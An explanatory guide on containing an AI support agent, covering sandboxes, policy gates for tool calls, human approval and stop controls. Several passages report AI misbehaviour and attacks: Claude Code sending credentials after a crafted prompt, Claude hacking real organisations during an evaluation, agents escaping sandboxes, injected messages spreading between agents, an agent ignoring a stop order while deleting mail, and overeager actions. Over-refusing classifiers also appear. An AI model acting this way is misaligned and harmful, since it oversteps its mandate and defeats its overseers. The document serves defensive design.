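Sandlock's overhead was low in its developers' tests. It added about 5 milliseconds to the startup of a simple command. Redis, a widely used database, handled 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Docker reached about 76% of the unrestricted speed. Sandlock's supervisor added about 35 microseconds to each network exchange it relayed, which is negligible next to a call to a language model. All these results come from one workstation, and Wang works for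 the company that develops Sandlock.

The evidence on security is more limited. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a forbidden file or connecting to an unlisted host, and every one gave the result the policy required. This confirms that the rules work as written but doesn't show how they would withstand an attacker. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock doesn't protect against kernel flaws or deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources, and they recommend small VMs where customers who might attack each other share a machine. Sandlock can discard a file but can't undo a network request. It does fail safely in some respects. For example, it refuses to run on a version of Linux that lacks the necessary features instead of applying weaker rules.

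### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic sells three products in which its model Claude can run code, and gives each a different boundary. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, attributes these choices to where the code runs and how well the user can judge it.

The chat site claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The user's computer isn't exposed, so the container mainly protects Anthropic's servers and keeps customers' data separate. The drawback is that Claude can't reach the user's own files or keep files between sessions.

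Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer and needs the files and tools there. At first, Anthropic relied on asking users for permission, but they soon paid less attention to the requests. It then added a sandbox that uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands in the sandbox can read files but can write only inside the project folder, and by default they cannot connect to the network. Permission requests fell by 84%. A process outside the sandbox can still run a command without these limits, for instance after the user approves it. Anthropic accepts this risk because most users are developers who understand the commands.

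Cowork is for office work, and its users can't be expected to judge shell code. Anthropic therefore chose a full VM that contains only the folders the user selects. Each folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. The user's credentials stay outside the VM, which receives a limited token for each session.

At first, the whole agent ran inside Cowork's VM, and no component outside could grant an exception. But the product was unusable if the VM failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent loop out and left only code execution inside. Willison recommends a similar arrangement, which he calls an external sandbox. Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out, partly because some have to work with other programs on the computer. Administrators now decide which of these servers to allow. The VM therefore confines the code Claude writes but not every tool Claude calls, which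 a customer could easily miss.

Another drawback of Cowork's VM is that the software that companies often install to watch their computers for attacks can't see inside it. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

The shop is closer to Cowork than to Claude Code. Customers trigger the scripts but must not approve anything, and the employees aren't programmers, so a boundary that depends on either group reading the script would fail.

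Anthropic's experience also supports putting limits outside the model. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking outside connections or access to the credentials file would have stopped the theft. The exercise used one carefully written prompt, so 24 in 25 isn't a general rate.

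The components that failed were mostly the ones Anthropic had built itself. The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp were dependable, but Anthropic's allowlist proxy let files leave through an approved address. Other custom-built sandboxes carry a similar risk, including Sandlock, whose supervisor is new code that every protected system has to trust.

### A minimum set of controls

NVIDIA's red team divides its controls into required and recommended ones. It requires three:

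- The sandbox blocks network connections except to known destinations.
- It blocks writing outside the workspace.
- It blocks writing to the agent's configuration files, even inside the workspace.

The last requirement exists because configuration files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA wants these files to change only when a person edits them directly, and doesn't accept approval through the agent's own interface. For the shop, this means keeping the manifest and the launcher's settings where no script can write to them.

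The recommended controls are broader:

- Block reading outside the workspace.
- Put the whole development environment in the sandbox, including extensions and the programs that start tools.
- Give the sandbox its own kernel through virtualization.
- Ask for approval every time an action would break the isolation, without remembering earlier answers.
- Supply secrets through a mechanism that doesn't reveal them to the agent.
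- Clean up or replace sandboxes so that code and secrets don't accumulate.

Blocking reads is only recommended, even though an agent can leak whatever it reads. OpenAI explains that reads are hard to block because compilers and other tools depend on libraries and settings all over the computer. Codex can therefore read most files that its user can. OpenAI accepts that these may include files containing secret keys, and relies partly on the lack of a network connection to keep the keys from leaking.

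That compromise is reasonable for a programmer's laptop but not for the support agent. Its script needs only one folder and a few libraries, and it has a connection to the carrier. The shop should require the limit on reading. It should also require the credential broker, because the tracking service needs a key.

### How hard a boundary is to bypass

Two products can both be described as restricting network access when one relies on a setting that the script can ignore and the other has no network device. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open project from March 2026, scores such restrictions from 0 to 4. The examples in the right-hand column apply its scale to the script's network access.

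| Score | Level | What it means for the script |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | It can connect anywhere |
| 1 | Cooperative | A setting names a proxy, but the script can ignore it |
| 2 | Software-enforced | All traffic passes through a proxy, whose rules the operator can change |
| 3 | Kernel-enforced | The kernel filters connections, and nobody can loosen the filter during the session |
| 4 | Structural | The sandbox has no network device |

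The project scores seven layers separately: isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. Separate scores show when a product is strong in one layer and weak in another. E2B, a hosted sandbox, scores 4 for isolation because it uses Firecracker, but 1 for credentials because they are inside the VM, where the agent can read them.

A higher strength score doesn't always make a control better for the job. The taxonomy also scores precision, which is how finely a control can distinguish between operations, from 0 to 3. Removing the network device scores 4 for strength but only 1 for precision, and it would stop the script from reaching the carrier. A mandatory proxy that checks individual pages scores 2 for strength and 3 for precision, and is more useful for this script.

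The scale also mixes different qualities. A credential broker scores 4 because the secret never enters the sandbox, but the broker is ordinary software and may have bugs. *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, the project's scoring guide, caps a restriction's score at 1 if there is any way to switch it off, yet the project gives Claude Code's isolation a 3 even though Claude Code can run a command outside its sandbox. The scores are most useful for deciding what to ask a supplier, and adding them up would make little sense.

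The scoring guide describes scores based on documentation as preliminary. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, reports that nearly all the product scores were inferred from documentation. It also notes that the taxonomy has no layer for what happens after containment fails, and that the logging score does not account for how quickly a warning reaches a person.

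### Testing the boundary

A configuration file shows what its author intended, which may differ from what the machine enforces. Willison complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for him to judge how much to trust them. Users may overlook a gap even when it is well documented. On Windows, AGNTCY's launcher accepts a ban on reading a folder and shows it in the printed policy, but doesn't yet enforce it.

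Anthropic's tests of Claude's hacking ability show the risk of assuming, without checking, that an environment has no internet access. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left access open. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations that it treated as part of the exercise. In August, the company wrote that the evaluations had relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment.

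An attempted connection at the start of each run would have revealed the mistake. The shop can check for such mistakes with a short test script, which it runs in the sandbox before the agent starts. The script tries to read the password file, write outside the working folder and connect to a server that the shop owns but hasn't listed. If any attempt succeeds, the agent doesn't start. The script should also open the exported table and look up a parcel, because a sandbox in which nothing works would pass the other checks. The shop should repeat the test after every update, since a new version of the operating system or the launcher may change what the rules do.

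A second layer helps if it doesn't depend on the same assumption as the first. The shop could ask its cloud provider to block all connections from the machine except those to the services it needs. This would still protect the shop if an employee forgot to set the script's own limits. But if an employee copied the same incorrect list of allowed services into both places, both layers would fail.

Such tests find missing rules, but not unknown flaws in the software that enforces them. Capable agents have also broken out of correctly configured sandboxes. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who concludes that an off-the-shelf VM can't contain a modern agent skilled at hacking.

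### Agents that leave messages for each other

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, raises a problem that would remain even if no agent escaped its sandbox. Green describes agents that ran in separate sandboxes but shared a store of software packages, where they left instructions that changed what other agents did. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green argues that email or shared documents could connect personal assistants in the same way. An injected message could then spread like a computer worm, with each agent passing it to the next.

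The first half of this argument rests on an actual incident, while the second is a prediction. Green cites evidence from OpenAI that models will pass on injected instructions when the instructions tell them to, but adds that nobody has yet seen such an attack outside a laboratory. The agents in the incident were also running in the same company's training and evaluation systems. Personal assistants from different companies, with different tasks, might follow each other's messages less readily. But the mechanism requires only an agent that reads text from strangers and writes text that other agents will read, and many assistants already do both.

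Isolation alone doesn't address this, because the messages travel through channels that the sandbox is supposed to leave open. A narrow scope helps, because the support agent can write only to the customer whose email it is answering. An injected message could go back to its sender but not on to the shop's other customers. The shop also has to keep instructions in one email from persisting until the agent handles the next, which is a reason to delete the working folder after every script and keep shared storage read-only. An assistant that can write to everyone in its owner's address book could pass an injected message on to all of them, however strong its VM.

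## Checking each tool call against a policy

The support agent's refund tool opens the same connection to the same database whether it pays €20 or €2,000. Only the amount inside the message differs. The kernel can check which program opened the connection, and a proxy can check where it leads, but neither check distinguishes the small refund from the large one.

A policy gate is software that reads each tool call before it runs, then allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. It receives the tool's name and arguments as separate, labelled values, so it can compare a refund amount with a limit. Unlike a cap inside a refund tool, the gate can also combine facts that no single tool holds, such as the verified sender of an email and the carrier's record of a parcel.

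Scripts still need the operating system's limits, because running one is a single call to the gate.

### From a tool call to a decision

The procedure is short:

1. The host program intercepts the model's request and passes it to the gate instead of running the tool.
2. The gate validates the form of the request. The tool must exist, and every argument must be present and of the right type.
3. The gate looks up any other facts the rules need, for example in the orders database.
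4. It finds the rules for this tool whose conditions the call meets.
5. If those rules conflict, refusing takes precedence over asking, and asking over allowing. If no rule matches, the gate refuses.
6. The gate logs its decision. A refused call goes back to the model as an error, and a held call waits for a person.
7. The host runs an allowed call, logs the result and returns it to the model.

Step 2 matters because some programs read "2.000" as two and others as two thousand, depending on the country's decimal sign. The gate should convert the amount to a number once and pass that number to the tool, because otherwise the gate could approve €2 and the tool could pay €2,000.

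The shop's rules for refunds could look like this:

```
tool: issue_refunds (order, amount_eur, reason)

1. refuse  when amount_eur <= 0 or amount_eur > 50
2. refuse  when the order's owner is not the verified sender
3. ask     when reason = "lost" and the carrier lists the parcel as delivered
4. allow   when the order exists
```

Suppose the agent proposes three refunds, each to a customer who wrote from the verified address on the order.

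| Call | Rules that match | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| €20 on order 1041 for a broken mug | 4 | Allow |
| €2,000 on order 1041 for a broken mug | 1 and 4 | Refuse |
| €35 on order 1052 for a lost parcel that the carrier lists as delivered | 3 and 4 | Ask an employee |

Rule 1 is hard to evade. The tool pays the amount in the call, so a hijacked model gains nothing by understating it. Rule 3 is weaker because it relies on the reason, which the model also supplies. A model could avoid triggering the rule by writing "damaged" instead of "lost".

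*NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into gates, keeps a record of facts that only tool results and the user's own messages can change. An agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer never enters the record. The shop should accept facts only from the database and the carrier, because its users are customers, whose messages may also be false.

The shop also has to decide what happens if the gate itself fails, perhaps because the database doesn't answer. The four gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) let the call through after such an error, so that a bug in a gate doesn't block legitimate work. For refunds, the shop should block the call instead, because otherwise an attacker who found an input that crashed the gate could use it to bypass the gate.

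### Progent's policy language

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give a full language for such rules, and the latest version, from May 2026, includes a check on how a policy may change during a task. Each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the tool's arguments, a fallback for refused calls and a priority number. Conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. The refund cap takes two rules:

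```
forbid issue_refunds when { not (amount_eur <= 50) }
       fallback return "Over the limit"  priority 1
allow  issue_refunds when { 0 < amount_eur }
       fallback return "Over the limit"  priority 1
```

Progent sorts the rules for a tool by priority and puts forbid rules before allow rules when priorities are equal. It applies the first rule whose conditions hold and blocks the call if there is no such rule.

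Priorities make exceptions possible. During a product recall, the shop could add an allow rule with priority 2 for refunds of up to €200 on the recalled item. But a priority set too high by mistake can cancel the cap, because an allow rule overrides any forbid rule with a lower priority. Progent therefore warns the policy's author when the conditions of two rules for the same tool can both be true. It finds these overlaps with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions.

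The fallback can end the agent's run, ask the user what to do or return a message to the model. By default, Progent returns a message with the reason for the refusal and a request to try other tools or arguments. Shi and colleagues found this useful with EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about patient records. Planted instructions led the agent to delete the database. When a hand-written rule blocked the deletion, the agent rewrote its code and answered the original question.

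The same message could do harm at the shop. An agent that can't refund €2,000 might change the call's arguments and refund €50 forty times instead, and rules that check one call at a time would allow every refund.

### Policies that a model writes and a solver checks

A policy in Progent starts with two sets of rules. People write the generic rules, which hold for every task and don't change while the agent works. A language model writes the task-specific rules from the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. Its instructions are to leave out tools the task doesn't need and to restrict an argument only if the request contains that argument's value.

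As in the rent example, the request often lacks a fact that the policy needs. After a tool call, the model therefore decides whether the result could help improve the rules. It decides without seeing the result, so hostile text in the result can't influence the decision. If the model decides that the result could help, a second prompt includes the result and asks for new rules, and hostile text can influence this step.

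In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Once the agent has found the list, it has to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes adding the tools for reading emails, looking up Slack details and posting messages. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, and the model might be fooled into allowing this too.

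The solver checks each proposed update before it takes effect. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. An update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

The solver can check whether an updated policy allows any call that the old one refuses. If it doesn't, Progent applies the update automatically. If it does, the update is an expansion and needs approval. This guarantees that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the policy. The researchers call this guarantee monotonic confinement.

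The paper defines an expansion as an update after which the set of allowed calls is strictly larger. An update that removes one right and adds another satisfies neither definition, but Progent has to treat it as an expansion for the guarantee to hold.

The solver can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate. Adding the three to-do list tools and adding the inbox-forwarding tool both enlarge the set, so whoever approves updates has to tell them apart. A developer can send expansions to a person, refuse them all or approve them all. Refusing them all would have stopped the to-do task after its first step, and approving them all would give up the guarantee. Only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so asking a person seems practical there.

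### Attack success and completed tasks

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB). In ASB, the attacker can also add one malicious tool to the agent's list.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the rules | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | People for common read-only tools, GPT-4o for the rest | 39.9% | 1.0% |
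| ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ASB | People | 70.3% | 0% |

The zero follows from the design of the test, because the attack needs the malicious tool and the hand-written rules allow only tools that the developer already trusts. The result shows the value of knowing which tools are genuine, which a developer usually does and a model may not. In an earlier version of the paper, most failures of the model-written rules involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of real ones.

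According to the paper, the agents remained about as useful with Progent on both benchmarks. The earlier version's detailed results are more mixed. Without an attack, the banking agent completed 87.5% of its tasks with or without Progent. Under attack, it completed 79.2% without Progent and 68.1% with it. Updating the policy helped the workplace chat agent most, because many of its requests didn't reveal which tools the task would need. Its share of completed tasks rose from 61.9% to 90.5%. Sharma and colleagues' independent test found no loss of completed tasks with Progent.

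The solver check is also necessary because the earlier version, which relied on the policy-writing model to recognise hostile updates, could be manipulated. When the researchers added a sentence telling that model to permit whatever the attack needed, attack success against the banking agent rose from 2.8% to 12.5%. Weaker models, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, let substantially more attacks through when they could update the policy than when they couldn't.

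Checking the rules took 0.002 seconds per task in those tests. Writing and updating them took almost 9 of the average task's 13 seconds. The shop doesn't need a model to write its refund rules, so its gate would add almost no delay.

### Separating the request from the approval

Many companies don't let employees approve their own expenses. This is an example of what accountants call separation of duties, the rule that no one person may both propose and approve a sensitive action. Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, applies it to agents in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. A planner drafts each action, and a policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person, whose silence counts as refusal. An executor with the necessary rights runs only what the gate has approved, and an auditor later reviews the records.

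The planner can submit an action as a record with an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed arguments, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a shell command. The gate also accepts ordinary commands, which are harder to check.

An agent could still obtain approval for one script and run another. Jing's first version allowed this because it checked the description of an action, not the file that would run. In end-to-end tests, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. The gate now records a fingerprint of the bytes it approves, and the executor recomputes it just before running them. Adding the executor's check raised the share of post-approval changes that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

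An approval also works only once. The system stopped 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval before this rule and all of them afterwards. *NOMOS* applies the same rule to failed calls and requires fresh approval for a retry, because an agent that keeps adjusting a failed call may end up with one that the user never saw.

Approval of a refund must be tied to the arguments of the tool call. If an employee approves €35 on order 1052, the approval must not work for €45, for another order or for a second payment of €35.

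The gate, its 17-rule policy file and the records are all outside the area the agent can write to. An agent that could edit the policy file could change the cap instead of having to trick the gate. Jing also keeps fingerprints of the gate and the policy outside this area, so an auditor can detect a later change.

### What the protection cost

Jing built a benchmark of 313 cases on a Windows computer. The main security metric uses 117 attacks that disguise a forbidden operation, for instance by using an old short form of a file name or deleting a file through Python instead of a shell command. Another 54 cases are ordinary tasks that the system should allow.

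| Configuration | Disguised attacks allowed | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox brought the last large improvement, because it restricts which files a command can reach, however the command is written. It also caused all six refusals of ordinary tasks. The gate's rules allowed writes to a temporary folder that the sandbox didn't make writable, so some tasks were approved and then failed. The shop can avoid such mismatches by generating both sets of limits from its manifest, although any error in the manifest would then affect both.

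With only 54 ordinary tasks, the result is consistent with a refusal rate anywhere from about 5% to 22%. The attack figures rest on the pessimistic assumption that the agent could approve its own requests, so they count an attack as allowed whenever a person is asked for approval. An attentive employee would stop some of these attacks.

The 7.7% also comes from a model of how the sandbox behaves. When Jing ran the relevant attacks in the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 that could test it took effect, or 7.6%. But the model had not predicted that any of these five would succeed, so the close match of the two rates is partly luck. One of the five deleted a file outside the permitted folder, on a different drive, which exposed a real gap.

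Mistakes can also go unnoticed when they make the gate stricter. A programming error made the gate refuse two whole kinds of action, and these refusals looked like caution in the benchmark's totals. A shop that counted only blocked refunds might similarly fail to notice that its gate refused every refund for a late parcel.

### One gate for every route

A rule for the refund tool doesn't help much if a plugin can reach the payment system without using that tool. The shop might have built-in tools for email, an MCP server for parcel tracking, a plugin from its accounting software and a sub-agent that drafts replies. Each could have its own permission settings, or none.

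*AGENTAO* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes an open-source program for running agents that puts all such tools in one registry and sends every call through the same permission check. The check applies to each tool call a sub-agent makes, so a sub-agent can't avoid it by acting for its parent. Plugins can add their own checks, which may refuse a call or refer an otherwise allowed call to a person.

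Agentao considers a call in a fixed order:

1. It refuses anything that its built-in safety checks forbid.
2. In read-only mode, it refuses every tool that can change something.
3. It applies the restrictions for the current run.
4. It applies the rules of the host application, which in this case is the shop's software.
5. It applies the rules of the current mode, such as writing only inside the project folder.
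6. If nothing has decided the call, it asks a person when the tool's registration requires confirmation, and otherwise allows the call.

The restrictions in step 3 come before the host's rules so that a broad allow rule can't override a limit set for one task. Step 6 is riskier because Agentao may run a call that no rule covers, depending on how someone described the tool when registering it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such descriptions can be incomplete or manipulated. Progent blocks calls that no rule covers, and the shop could do the same by ending its own rules with one that refuses everything else.

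In one of the paper's examples, which is close to the shop's case, a support agent may look up customers and draft replies freely, but may send a reply without review only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9. The model supplies that number as an argument of the call. A model that has followed a hostile email could write 0.95, and the gate would apply the rule correctly and send the message. Passing every tool call through one gate ensures that the rule runs, but the shop still has to base the rule on a fact that the model can't choose. Jin and colleagues report no measurements of Agentao's security or speed.

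### Fixed rules and model judges

None of the shop's four rules can detect that a €40 refund is for a mug that never broke. A second language model could read the email and find that the customer describes a blue mug but ordered a red one. Such a model acts as a classifier, sorting proposed calls into acceptable and unacceptable.

Fixed rules are more predictable than a language model's judgment because they give the same answer whenever the call and the facts are the same. Jing instructed Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra to require approval before anything dangerous, then gave each model the same 150 cases five times. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model, so a single test is a poor guide to how a model will judge the same call next time.

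Together, the three models let through 94.7% of the disguised attacks. This figure overstates how weak they are, because it again counts a request for confirmation as letting the attack through, and GPT-6 Astra asked for confirmation in about a third of its answers. The test also used one general instruction, and a judge built for the task can do better. In Sharma and colleagues' comparison, Permission Assistant limited access about as well as written policies did, but Claude Code's Auto mode left much more access open.

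A model can help most with coverage, because rules cover only what their author foresaw. The rules listed in *ActGov* (2026) range from general ones, such as refusing a call whose target came from untrusted text, to very particular ones, such as blocking certain checks of an account balance after a payment. Several apply to only one of the two benchmarks used, which suggests that rules must be tailored heavily to the job. That may be manageable for a narrow job. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, a single gate that checked whether a cancellation was allowed accounted for most of the improvement in completed tasks.

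A faulty rule makes the same mistake every time, so a test can reproduce it and a correction lasts, whereas a model's mistakes depend on wording, which an attacker can keep changing. Models can also refuse too much. In the earlier version of *Progent*, Shi and colleagues tested a classifier that scanned tool results for injections and stopped the agent when it detected one. It reduced successful attacks on the banking agent to zero, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 87.5% to 37.5%. That classifier judged incoming text, though, and a model judging proposed calls has more information to use.

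*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines the two methods in a gate that runs before each call that changes something. Code first checks the arguments against earlier tool results. A judge model then answers questions written for that tool, using the policy, the conversation and the proposed call. If the gate flags the call, the agent may submit it again. After a second flag, the feedback directs the agent to answer the user instead.

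That second chance suits an agent that makes honest mistakes. For refunds, the shop should give the judge less say over the rules and more over the agent:

run the call only if the rules allow it and the judge doesn't object.

Even if the judge is fooled, the shop is then at least as well protected as it would be by the rules alone. The drawback is that the judge may refuse legitimate calls. If it wrongly stopped 2% of them, and its errors were independent, a task with five legitimate calls would have at least one wrongful refusal about 10% of the time (1 − 0.98^5). Using the judge only for the refund would keep this at 2%. Jing likewise proposes adding a model to assess context while leaving the final decision to fixed rules, but has not tested the combination.

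The shop could also have an employee decide on the refunds that the judge objects to, instead of refusing them. This would avoid most wrongful refusals, provided there were few enough of these refunds that the employee still read each one before approving it.

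## Asking a person and stopping an agent

The shop's gate holds a €35 refund because the customer reports a lost parcel and the carrier lists it as delivered. An employee can phone the carrier or ask the customer for details, which the gate cannot do. But each request takes the employee's attention away from other requests and other work, so the shop has to choose carefully what to ask. It also needs a way to stop the agent when something has already gone wrong.

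### What to ask about

A person should review an action if a mistake would be hard to undo, cost a lot or harm someone else. A person should also review any request to widen the agent's scope, because it affects everything the agent does afterwards. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the coding agent's actions in place of the user. Its default rules are similar and block mass deletion, changes to the agent's own permissions, and changes to shared resources or to jobs the agent didn't start.

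A practical rule is for the agent to ask the employee when an action is hard to undo and either the amount is also unusual or the facts conflict. Asking about every irreversible action would send the employee too much. A sent email can't be recalled, for example, but the shop can't have someone read every reply about a delivery date.

Tool descriptions don't help much with this. An MCP server can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that these flags don't directly state how to reverse an action, who may reverse it, what that costs or how long it remains possible. Moving an email to a bin that keeps it for 30 days is less serious than erasing it at once, although the tools for both are destructive. The shop has to add the missing details to its risk register.

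In AGENTSAFE, the risk register also marks the kinds of action that always go to a person for review. The reviewer sees the proposed action, the reason for it and its likely effects, and can approve, change or refuse the action. The reviewer should be cautious about the reason if it comes from the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from its classifier's input so that the agent's arguments can't lead to a bad decision.

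### What the reviewer has to see

Many approval requests show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 cases, the request was uninformative. For example, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever code the script contains.

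For the lost parcel, the employee needs to know the exact action (a payment of €35 on order 1052) and its effect, including any earlier refunds to the same customer. The employee also needs to know the source of each fact, because the customer claims the parcel is missing, while the delivery record comes from the carrier.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such information helps. In its main example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. A hostile note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. Eighty volunteers made 12 decisions each, using one of four kinds of approval request. Half the proposed actions broke the user's instructions.

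| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of rearranging those facts is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden actions, and they may do worse in real work, where far fewer than half of actions are forbidden. The extra reading time is manageable if the shop asks ten questions a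 day, but not if it asks a thousand.

### What Anthropic's figures measure

Three figures from Anthropic often appear in arguments about human approval, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| About 93% | Permission requests that Claude Code's users approved | The company's usage data, with no sample size given |
| 84% | Fall in permission requests with sandboxing | Anthropic's internal usage, with no sample size given |
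| About 17% | Overeager actions that auto mode let through | 52 real actions |

The 84% figure, first published in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), measures interruptions. It doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented or whether users judged the remaining requests more carefully.

The 17% figure concerns overeager actions, in which the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, such as by using a password it happened to find. Anthropic collected the 52 examples from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes harm that nobody noticed. The classifier missed nine of the 52, which is consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user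 had said as consent. It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

The approval rate has since risen from 93% to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither number proves that people review carelessly, because the rate depends mainly on how many requests deserve a refusal. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a reviewer who reads every request and refuses only those five approves 99.5%, while one who approves everything without reading approves 100%.

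Planting a dangerous request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is strong evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated requests. But the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

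People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants from outside the software industry supervised 18 agent actions in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. This study was also a simulation, so low stakes can't explain the whole difference. Plain-language descriptions and a short session probably helped.

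### Fewer requests and no lasting grants

A firm boundary reduces approval requests because the agent can work freely inside it. The shop doesn't need to approve a script that can read only one folder and has no network connection. But fewer requests may not make people stricter. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight harmless actions and left ten to the participants. They blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the people who decided on all eighteen actions. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue.

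Each approval should also cover only one action, as NVIDIA recommends for actions that break isolation, but users often grant lasting approval to avoid interruptions. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule by June 2026 that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, which permits nearly as much. Tying an approval to the exact bytes of a script avoids this problem.

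Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. They also want users to be able to indicate whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach. If the employee refuses the €35 refund, the agent shouldn't then ask for €30.

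Standing rules written in advance did poorly in Yan's study. A third group set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but asking blocks overreach only if the person refuses, and they approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked to approve every action. Yan recruited some of its members later, without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

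If nobody answers, the gate should block the action. If it approved requests that expired, an attacker could send the claim at three in the morning and wait. Claude Code's auto mode asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the run if there is nobody to ask.

Refusals can halt useful work. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, the monitor had incomplete records and blocked every action whose history it couldn't establish, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 76.7%. If every false block ended the task, auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4% would end about 55% of tasks with 200 reviewed calls, assuming independent errors. Auto mode therefore returns the refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer method.

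The shop can limit the disruption by holding only the payment. The agent tells the customer that a colleague will check the claim, then moves on to the next email. A customer whose parcel really is lost waits until morning, which is reasonable for a €35 refund. The same rule would be a poor one for an agent that orders urgent medicine, where the operator should pay for someone to be on call.

### From slowing the agent to shutting it down

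Yan also describes a safety researcher whose agent began deleting messages from her inbox, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. It didn't stop when she told it to. A typed instruction to stop is only more text for the model. *The Law of Stop* (2026) argues that stopping an agent has to depend on controls the agent can't alter, disable or circumvent.

Those controls also have to verify who is giving the order. *The Law of Stop* recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative rights on the instructions of a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. The shop's stop button should therefore require an employee's login and send its signal to the launcher, and emails should not be able to trigger it.

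Khan and colleagues propose escalating responses so that a small anomaly doesn't shut down the whole service. AGENTSAFE puts read-only operation in a separate fallback component, but it could also be a step before the final shutdown.

| Response | Example at the shop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the calls | One refund every ten minutes after an unusual number of claims | Wrong refunds continue, only more slowly |
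| Pause | No new steps while an employee reads the last few replies | A script that is already running may continue |
| Isolate | No access to the orders database after a script looks for passwords | The agent still has the data it has read |
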